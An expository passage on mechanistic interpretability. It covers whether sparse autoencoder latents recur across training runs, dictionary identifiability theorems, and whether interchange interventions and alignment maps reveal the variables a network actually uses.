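Changing an SAE's width or sparsity level gives it a different task, so we would expect some of its latents to change. Retraining the SAE with the same settings but new random initial weights tests realism more directly. If a network has one correct dictionary and SAEs can find it, training should reach it from almost any initial weights.

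### Two measures of agreement

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so the researchers matched them across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoders' directions and once on the decoders', and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The 30% figure mentioned earlier comes from larger SAEs, with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B.

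Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features that the model truly uses.

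Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more hopeful. They also paired latents with the Hungarian algorithm, but they used only the decoders' directions and reported the average similarity of the pairs:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\cos\!\left(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ in one dictionary and $d'_{\pi(i)}$ is the direction of its matched latent in the other. Top-k SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80, while two dictionaries of random directions would score below 0.2.

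Two dictionaries can have an average similarity of 0.80 when only 42% of their latents pass the 0.7 test. This would happen if 42% of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.65. If every pair had a similarity of 0.69, the average would be 0.69 and no latents would pass.

The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference, because Paulo and Belrose's unmatched latents often had similarities far below 0.65. Song and colleagues used narrower SAEs and, for each type, reported the settings that gave the highest agreement. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty than between top-k SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. This may be because many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were hardly ever active, which lowered the average over all latents. Rare latents were much less consistent in general.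 In their top-k SAEs, the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common.

### Too little data, poor training or real ambiguity

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that, under four conditions, an SAE trained on a fraction of the data ends up with the same dictionary as one trained on all of it as the amount of data grows. Both must have the same objective, there must be enough data for the average loss to settle, training must reach the lowest loss, and only one dictionary may have that loss, apart from reordering. So two runs with the same objective can disagree because they had too little data, because training got stuck, or because several dictionaries are equally good. The last of these is the main concern for realists.

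The amount of training data affects how closely an SAE's latents match those of another SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues found that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched the other's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well long before its latents stabilize, so good reconstruction is not evidence that another run would find the same latents.

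### Ninety-six runs on one layer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed study of repeated training in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They trained every SAE on the same billion tokens in the same order.

They took one SAE as a reference and compared each of its latents with those of the other 95 SAEs. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if any latent there had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. This rule lets two latents match the same counterpart, but one-to-one pairing gave almost identical results. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were close to this average. Roughly half were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and 8% to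 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

Automatic descriptions of unstable latents often concerned spelling, as in "the substring 'wr' at the start of words". Descriptions of stable latents more often concerned meaning or grammar, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable latents and 32% of those of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable 88% of the time.

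Removing unstable latents did much less damage than removing stable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair, because stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. In another test, they pooled latents from many runs, built an SAE from those that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much of the variance as an ordinary SAE.

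The share of unstable latents fell at first as the researchers increased training from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, but then levelled off at about 8%. This suggests that part of the disagreement comes from real ambiguity, at least under the SAE's loss.

### Subspaces that repeat

The directions of the unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and roughly the same dimensions in each run. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents accounted for nearly as much of the variation among another run's. A simple classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents by their directions did about as well on other runs.

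Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that training runs often recover the same subspace but with different axes. The evidence is suggestive, but these subspaces are large. By the study's measure, the stable latents spread over about 620 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the unstable ones over about 450 to 500. A random direction would have more than half its squared length inside a subspace of even that smaller size.

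A circle shows how a subspace can repeat when its axes don't. Suppose a network represents a cyclical quantity by points spread evenly round a circle, so that $h = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. We can choose any angle $\varphi$ and use the axes $u = (\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$ and $v = (-\sin\varphi, \cos\varphi)$. Then

$$h = \cos(\theta - \varphi)\,u + \sin(\theta - \varphi)\,v$$

The strengths in an SAE can't be negative, so the SAE needs four latents, $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$, two of which are active at almost every point. For every $\varphi$, the reconstruction is perfect and the average sparsity penalty is $4\lambda/\pi$, or about 1.27λ. The loss is therefore the same for every pair of axes, and the random initialization determines which pair the SAE learns.

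Both measures of agreement would make these runs look consistent, even though there are no correct axes to find. With four latents in a plane, each is at most 45 degrees from its partner in another run, so its similarity is at least 0.707. A threshold of 0.7 would count every latent as shared, and the average similarity over many runs would be 0.90. The ambiguity is easier to see in larger subspaces. In four dimensions, each new axis can be an equal mixture of the four old ones, with a similarity of only 0.5 to each.

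Sparsity can single out a pair of axes if the data are uneven. For example, if nearly all the points are close to the four places where one pair of axes crosses the circle, those axes have a penalty of about λ, while axes turned by 45 degrees have one of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the first pair.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in many different directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs found the eighty almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those twenty directions were in the data, and the researchers recovered some of them from what the SAE's reconstructions had left out, though the method relied on knowing how many there were. So latents may fail to repeat because there are no correct axes, as on the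 circle, or because SAEs can't find the correct ones. The researchers add that they haven't shown that every unstable latent in a language model arises in this way.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts in language models seem to have shapes like the circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, colours, years and temperatures along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to the centre of the "Thursday" points, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

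An SAE can represent such a shape with a few latents that span its subspace and combine at every point, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. It can also use many latents that each cover one stretch of the shape, which they call tiling. Sparsity favours tiling. For example, if the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, an SAE with one latent per day has one latent active at a time and a penalty of λ, while an SAE that uses the four axes has two active and a penalty of about 1.27λ.

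In practice, the SAEs did some of both. Several latents for years were active on years with a particular last digit, while others responded to the decade. Even with the best choice of latents, rebuilding a shape well took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement between runs arises because one shape has many equally good sets of axes and many equally good tilings. They think interpretability researchers should treat the shapes themselves as the basic units. The angles in the modular addition network fit this view, since each is one variable with two dimensions.

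### When the data determine the dictionary

Mathematicians have studied when data determine a dictionary since long before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Let $D$ be a table whose columns are the directions, and let $z$ be the list of strengths, at most $k$ of which are not zero. The data are activations $h = Dz$. The dictionary is identifiable if any other one that fits the same data equally well, with lists that are just as sparse, has the form

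$$D' = D\,P\,S$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $S$ changes only their signs and lengths. Theorems of this kind need the strengths to be sparse, the directions that occur together to be sufficiently different, and the features to occur in varied combinations.

The simplest version of the second requirement is the spark condition, which Song and colleagues take from earlier work. It requires that if $Dz = Dz'$, and $z$ and $z'$ each have at most $k$ nonzero entries, then $z = z'$. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane meet the condition for $k = 1$. They fail for $k = 2$ because features 1 and 2 together, each at strength 1, give the same activation as feature 3 at strength −1, and the condition allows negative strengths.

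If the spark condition holds and reconstruction is perfect, $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ suitably chosen activations are enough to determine a dictionary of $m$ directions. For 16 directions with three active at a time, that means 940,800 activations. For the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, the number is more than $10^{360}$. Far fewer may be enough in practice. Top-k SAEs came close to the true dictionary in Song and colleagues' artificial data, which had 16 directions and 50,000 inputs. But nobody could collect enough activations from a language model to rely on the theorem, and SAEs don't reconstruct those activations perfectly.

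### Why a stable dictionary isn't enough

Even if every training run found the same dictionary, the runs might learn different encoders for it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, given any encoder, there is another that reconstructs every activation just as well but activates different latents on some inputs.

Their proof uses four directions in one plane, for example

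$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2, 1), \quad d_4 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1, 2)$$

The activation (1, 1) equals $d_1 + d_2$, but also $0.745\,(d_3 + d_4)$. Each description has two active latents and no error. Two analysts with the same dictionary could therefore give completely different accounts of what the network represents at that moment. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, not which dictionaries avoid the problem.

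A well-known sufficient condition is the restricted isometry property. It requires the reconstruction to have nearly the same length as the list of strengths:

$$(1 - \delta)\,\lVert z \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1 + \delta)\,\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$, with a small $\delta$. For two directions of length one, $\delta$ is just the size of their cosine similarity, so the condition holds easily if they are nearly perpendicular. For the four directions above it fails, since $d_1 + d_2 - 0.745\,(d_3 + d_4)$ has length zero although its strengths don't.

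Checking every combination of latents in a large dictionary would take far too long. Nelson and colleagues therefore use an approximate version that covers only combinations found in the data. They require the inequality to hold for the combined set of latents active on either of two inputs. They prove that two separately trained SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and strengths if the inequality holds for these sets, reconstruction error is low, and the data are varied enough. The differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

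"Varied enough" means two things. First, the strengths of latents that are active together must vary freely, not always in step. When Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, they found that the original version of this assumption was too weak and strengthened it. Second, for every latent, there must be pairs of inputs that share that latent and no other. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic reason for such requirements, which is that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always occur together.

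This last requirement is a problem for a realist who responds to feature splitting by saying that a network has both general and specific features. If a comma activates both a punctuation feature and a comma feature, any two inputs that share the comma feature also share the punctuation feature, so the theorem doesn't apply. The earlier calculation with punctuation directions shows that the ambiguity can actually occur.

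### Recovering the true features

Nelson and colleagues' theorem is about agreement between runs. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when an SAE recovers the features that actually produced the data. They prove that the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error is the true one, and the only one, if four assumptions hold:

- the activation is a sum of features that occur independently of one another
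- the features are so sparse that almost every input has at most one
- no two features have directions less than 90 degrees apart
- the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features

When features are less sparse, the SAE can give misleading feature strengths even if its directions are right. In one of their examples, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The SAE gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature looks weaker than the first even though it is twice as strong.

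The assumption about angles is also restrictive. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for at most $2n$ directions that are all at least 90 degrees apart, so a 768-dimensional layer could have at most 1,536 features. The superposition hypothesis allows far more.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) goes further in one respect, proving that a particular training procedure finds all the true features, not just that the best possible dictionary contains them. This proof also assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. None of these theorems gives a reason to think that a language model's activations have this form.

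### An SAE designed to be identifiable

Nelson and colleagues also changed the top-k SAE to bring it closer to their theorem. They allowed negative strengths, so that one latent could replace two opposite ones. They added a penalty for breaking the approximate isometry condition, then replaced the one-step encoder with one that revises its output several times. The table shows how well separate runs agreed after each change in turn. "Directions" is the average similarity of paired latents. "Active latents" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs.

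| SAE | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active latents | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Encoder with several steps added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data that fitted the theory, the final version was almost perfectly consistent. On Pythia's activations it was slightly less consistent than an ordinary SAE, although it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four. The ordinary SAE's results also confirm that similar dictionaries don't guarantee that matching latents are active on the same input. Its directions had an average similarity of 0.81 between runs, but only about 23 of the 40 latents active on an input in one run had partners active in the other.

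Nelson and colleagues suspect that training has trouble finding the best solution on real activations, and say that their SAEs may also have been too small. A third possibility is that Pythia's activations aren't sparse sums of fixed directions, in which case better training wouldn't make the theorem apply. The curved shapes in Llama are a reason to take this seriously.

### Agreement between runs and truth about the network

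Two training runs can produce different dictionaries even when both recover the true features. One of Song and colleagues' artificial data sets had 80 true features, and the SAEs trained on it had 160 latents. Each SAE contained a good match for nearly every true feature, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77 because the runs used their spare latents differently.

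Worse, runs can agree because they make the same mistake. In feature hedging, for example, every successful run will find the same mixture of two correlated features. Perfect consistency would show only that the training objective has one best solution, which in this case is wrong.

Runs can also agree because they share a starting point. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that one type of SAE seemed very stable only because all the runs began from the same clusters of data. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used a single random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection. They warn that another group's success in matching latents across layers of Gemma probably depended on this shared seed.

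Restricting an SAE may make it more consistent but less accurate. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, 81% of the latents in an SAE with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were stable and almost none were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the top-k SAE. In the artificial data with 16 features, Song and colleagues found that this kind of SAE had a similarity of 0.63 to the true dictionary, compared with 0.97 for a top-k SAE.

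Retraining is more informative with a control. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found with other models, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Stability therefore reflects a difference between trained and untrained networks that description scores can miss.

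### What each view can claim

Realists can point to the large group of latents that appear in almost every run and account for most of the SAE's effect on GPT-2's predictions. These are good candidates for variables of the network. For the remaining latents, a realist can treat a subspace that recurs across runs as a single variable with several dimensions, or maintain that it contains true directions that SAEs can't find. These are different claims about the network, and training the same SAE again won't show which is right. The theorems don't help the realist much, since they assume that activations have a certain structure.

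The results suit the pattern view, and Barez and colleagues come close to that view when they advise researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition". But different axes for the same plane are weak evidence that a network contains rival patterns. Anyone can convert one set of axes into the other, and both lead to the same predictions, so they are more like Celsius and Fahrenheit than like the two accounts of Ella. Latents that appear in only one run, such as the one for Supreme Court citations, are better examples of different patterns. A pattern theorist still has to show that these latents shorten the description, but removing unstable latents from the GPT-2 dictionaries made little difference to it.

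Strong deflationists can fairly say that some entries in any SAE's dictionary are there because of its random starting weights. They have more difficulty explaining the entries that recur across runs. All 96 runs used the same tool and the same text, but that doesn't explain the agreement, because an SAE trained in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable latents. Something that GPT-2 acquired in training must be responsible. A deflationist can accept this and still deny that the stable latents are parts of the network's computation, because a regularity can recur in a trained network's activations without any later layer using it.

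## Whether interventions show which variables a network uses

When several dictionaries describe a network's activations equally well, a realist can reply that the right variables are the ones the network uses. Researchers can look for these variables by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as expected.

Researchers have two main ways to intervene besides ablation, which deletes part of a computation. In steering, they add a multiple of some direction to an activation. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and replace part of the base's activation with the same part of the source's. Interchange interventions are the best test of what a part represents. An ablation can show that a part matters, but an interchange intervention also requires researchers to predict which output the network will produce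 after the swap.

### Two pairs of items

Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and should answer "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm uses two variables, $B_1$ and $B_2$. $B_1$ is true if the first pair matches, and $B_2$ is true if the second pair does. The answer is "yes" when $B_1$ and $B_2$ have the same value.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a tiny network for this task. In a slightly adapted version, each item $x_i$ is 0 or 1, and the first layer computes

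$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

Let $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$. Then $p$ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and $q$ does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big)$$

and the answer is "yes" when $y$ is 0. If exactly one pair matches, $y$ is 0.01, so the answer is "no".

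We hypothesize that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together hold $B_1$, and that $h_3$ and $h_4$ together hold $B_2$. We take 0, 0, 1, 0 as the base and 1, 0, 1, 1 as the source. The network outputs "no" for both, since each has one matching pair. If we copy $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source into the base, $p$ and $q$ are both 1 and the network outputs "yes". The algorithm gives the same result, because changing $B_1$ to false in the base makes both variables false. The network and the algorithm agree for all 256 choices of base and source.

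An algorithm that passes every such test is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing one of its variables has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this framework partly to keep interpretability researchers from telling "just-so" stories about models. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where each variable is. Researchers therefore usually also require a separate part of the network for each variable.

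Swaps use only values that the network produces on some input, whereas steering can go beyond them. Suppose the first pair is 0, 1, so that $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 1, and we add 1 to $h_1$. Under Geiger and colleagues' rule for reading $B_1$, the pair matches if $h_1$ equals $h_2$, which is now true. But $p$ is 2, and later layers treat the pair as different. An account can be right about the network's behavior on every input and still fail when steering puts the network in a state that no input produces.

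### Two ways to divide one circuit

Geiger and colleagues also describe a rival set of variables for the algorithm. $D_1$ is true if the first pair matches, and $D_2$ is true if the final answer is "yes". This set contains the same information, since the second pair matches exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the same.

The two sets differ in what counts as changing one variable. The answer changes if we change $B_1$ and leave $B_2$ alone, but not if we change $D_1$ and leave $D_2$ alone. To change $D_1$ alone in the network's first layer, we have to alter both halves of the layer at once. If we treat that as a single basic operation, the rival account passes the test too.

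A realist can object that no separate part of the first layer holds the final answer, so $D_2$ has no place there. This objection works when we can treat the neurons as the network's parts. We can't do that in most layers of a language model, because information may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore have to allow some change of coordinates before they look for separate parts, and how much they allow is critical.

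### Maps that fit any algorithm

The standard method is distributed alignment search. Researchers choose an algorithm and train an invertible map from an activation to new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. To train the map, they swap those coordinates between inputs, undo the map, let the network continue, and adjust the map until the outputs match the algorithm's. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes this as a search over linear subspaces, because the map is normally a rotation. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

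Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any invertible map, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can
- different inputs always give different activations, in every layer
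- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer
- the network solves the task

These are mild conditions. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights meet the second one with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

In the proof, every input produces a distinct activation, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, calculate the algorithm's variable, and put the result in one coordinate. The other coordinates keep enough information to identify the input. After a swap, the coordinates often form a combination that no input produces. The map can send each of these combinations back to an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. It never runs out of such activations, because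 the swaps are countable and the activations that lead to a given output are uncountable. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, like the list of pairings that seems to make the weather play chess.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such a map can be trained, since a proof that one exists doesn't show this. They trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons on the task with two pairs, using lists of four numbers as items. With linear maps, the algorithm that uses both equalities fitted the first two layers much better than the third, but with nonlinear maps it fitted all three almost perfectly. In a network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

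They also used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names come back in the same order or the reverse. Only the two larger models learned the task. But nonlinear maps reached 100% on models of every size before training, when none of the models could do the task.

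The exception was another algorithm for the two pairs, which copies the first item into a variable and does everything else in the last step. With 1.28 million training examples, no map scored much above 50%. With only 1,000 examples, a nonlinear map reached 99% on those same examples. So the maps that the theorem guarantees may be too complicated to learn in practice, and a high score on the training examples means little.

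### The same problem with probes

Researchers met this problem earlier with probes, which are decoders trained on labelled activations to detect some property. Suppose a layer only stored a text letter by letter. A powerful enough probe could still learn from its labels to detect sarcasm in that layer's activations, even though the layer does nothing to separate sarcastic remarks from sincere ones.

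Many researchers turned to interventions because a probe can only show that information is present, whereas an intervention changes what the network does. Sutter and colleagues show that alignment maps raise the same worry as probes, because the map itself can contain the structure that researchers think they have found in the network. They list several attempts to fix probing, such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise, measuring how its accuracy rises with its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe what it has learned. They think none of these settled the debate.

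Of these, counting bits suits the real-pattern view best. A map that amounts to a lookup table would save no bits once we counted its own length, even if it passed every intervention test.

### Thousands of accounts of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many competing accounts without using flexible maps. They trained networks small enough that they could check nearly every candidate account. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

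They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85 that do so perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such labelings each, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under swaps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

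Larger networks allowed more accounts. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, but with no clear further reduction beyond four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

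These totals are weaker evidence against realism than they appear. Méloux and colleagues count two accounts as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a network may do the same calculation in several places, as an aircraft may have two altimeters, in which case a complete account should mention all of them.

The search from circuits also didn't use swaps, which can rule out accounts that fit every ordinary input. For example, this network computes XOR for inputs $a$ and $b$:

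$$s = a + b, \qquad t = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1), \qquad \text{output} = s - 2t$$

We can label $s$ as OR and $t$ as AND. We can then describe the output as "$s$ is on and $t$ is off" or as "$s$ and $t$ differ". Both descriptions are right for all four inputs, because $t$ is never on when $s$ is off. If we run the network on (0, 0) but give $t$ the value it has on (1, 1), the output is −2. If we count any output below ½ as 0, this result agrees with the first description and contradicts the second.

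The 159 matches are harder for a realist to dismiss, because they passed the test with swaps and include two different algorithms. The network might run both, or XOR, which has only four inputs apart from noise, might allow too few different swaps to tell them apart. Méloux and colleagues also report that preferring simpler or sparser accounts didn't narrow them to one. They accept that larger models might behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear must show why.

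### What later layers can read

Analysts could try to rule out maps that fit everything by allowing only simple ones. Sutter and colleagues object that this requires a reason to believe that networks store information simply, and that we have no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy. If analysts prefer linear maps only because they are easier to understand, the pattern theorist is right that the choice depends partly on the analysts' purposes.

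A realist can give a better reason, which is that each neuron in the next layer begins by taking a dot product, so it can read a direction directly but not an arbitrary function of the activation. The network's weights also show which directions it reads. In the tiny network for two pairs, a linear probe could recover $h_1 - h_2$, which records which of the first two items is larger. But later layers give $h_1$ and $h_2$ equal weight, so they respond only to the sum, $p$, and don't use the difference. Swapping values between the pairs 0, 1 and 1, 0 therefore has no effect on the answer.

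The same reasoning explains the third layer in Sutter and colleagues' experiment. In their description of the network, only a weighted sum for each answer follows that layer. Suppose the two equalities were still there as separate linear variables. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" would then be $f(B_1) + g(B_2)$, plus a constant from whatever we leave unchanged. It would have to be positive when the variables are the same and negative when they differ. But

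$$[f(\text{true}) + g(\text{true})] + [f(\text{false}) + g(\text{false})] = [f(\text{true}) + g(\text{false})] + [f(\text{false}) + g(\text{true})]$$

and adding the constant to all four brackets keeps the sides equal. The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. By the third layer, the network must already have combined the equalities into an answer. The linear map's poor score there was correct, and the nonlinear map succeeded by supplying a step for which the network had no layers left.

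So a limit on maps can reflect a fact about the network, but the limit shouldn't always be linearity. Several layers together can extract information that a single dot product can't, so an early layer may hold variables in a form that a linear map would miss. For a realist, the suitable limit is whatever the remaining layers can extract, which differs from layer to layer and is much harder to calculate. Researchers who use linear maps everywhere do so partly for convenience.

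### Linear maps that still mislead

Even a linear map can combine variables that the network keeps separate. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. The same layer has a separate direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

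Some illustrative numbers show what can go wrong. Let the neuron be −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and let the other direction be −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" is then (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" is (2, −1). Now take the direction halfway between the two, at 45 degrees to each, and swap the component along it from the second sentence into the first:

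$$(-2, -1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)$$

The activation along the verb direction is now positive, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". No later layer uses the neuron's output, but the result makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb.

Ordinary sentences would expose this mistake, since the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". The mistake would be much harder to notice if the unused neuron recorded whether the subject was plural, because the account would then be right about every unedited sentence. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, the researchers found that distributed alignment search can learn such "parasite features" with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. The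 results fit Shi and colleagues' condition for claims of causal deployment, that a change must affect behaviour by the claimed route.

A realist can again appeal to what later layers read, since they do not read the neuron. In real models, though, it is rarely so clear that a direction is unused. *Parasite Features* defines the problem in terms of two directions that operate independently in the model, but acknowledges that it is difficult to say exactly what operating independently means in a deep network.

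### Names that the map has never met

Another remedy is to test an account on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' high scores came from sentences that were not used to train the maps, but the names in them had appeared in the training sentences. When the test sentences used entirely different names, even a complex map failed on the Pythia model with random weights. On the trained model, a nonlinear map still scored perfectly and a linear one scored reasonably well.

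This is the study's best evidence against strong deflationism. The maps had the same freedom in both cases, so the difference must come from something the model acquired in training. The result gives realists less support, because the study tested only one algorithm for the task. A rival algorithm might have worked equally well on the new names.

The result also shows that new test data must differ from the original data in a relevant way, since new sentences with old names didn't reveal the problem. A researcher who wants to rely on an account in some setting has to consider how that setting differs from the data the account was based on, and different users will care about different settings. A realist can accept this, because the true account should pass whichever of these tests people choose to run.

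### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence about a network's internals into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from that layer | Whether the layer has any part in producing refusals |
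| Intervention: changing the layer changes how often the model refuses | Changes there affect refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual: for one harmful answer, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change matters for that prompt | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

Researchers often claim more than their interventions show. If copying the activity of one part of a model from one input to another produces a refusal, that activity is sufficient for refusal in those cases. It may not be necessary, because the model may have another route to the same output. A direction that makes a model more polite can be used to control politeness, but it may mix several concepts or work by a route the model doesn't normally use. Before calling it one of the model's own variables, Joshi and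 colleagues would want it to work on new kinds of input, leave unrelated behaviour alone, and combine predictably with other interventions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the methods had established.

Requiring several kinds of evidence to agree is therefore sensible, for much the same reason that scientists became more confident that atoms exist once different experiments agreed. A lookup table may pass every swap on familiar data but fail on new names, and a parasite feature may pass the swaps but fail when someone examines which directions later layers read. Méloux and colleagues also recommend this approach, but they don't show that it would leave only one account of their networks.

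The remaining disagreement between realists and pattern theorists is whether enough kinds of intervention would leave a single account of which variables a network uses. Joshi and colleagues think that experiments can only narrow the possibilities to a group of accounts that agree on every interaction tried so far. They compare these accounts to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that nobody can tell apart by looking at them or weighing them but that a magnet separates at once. Realists hope that new kinds of intervention will separate the accounts in the same way, and claim that enough of them would leave only one.

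A pattern theorist sees no reason to expect that. Méloux and colleagues point out that it may not matter for some purposes, since an account that predicts and controls a network's behaviour is useful even if other accounts do so equally well. Williams and colleagues go further, arguing that the best way to divide up a network may depend on whether the aim is to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

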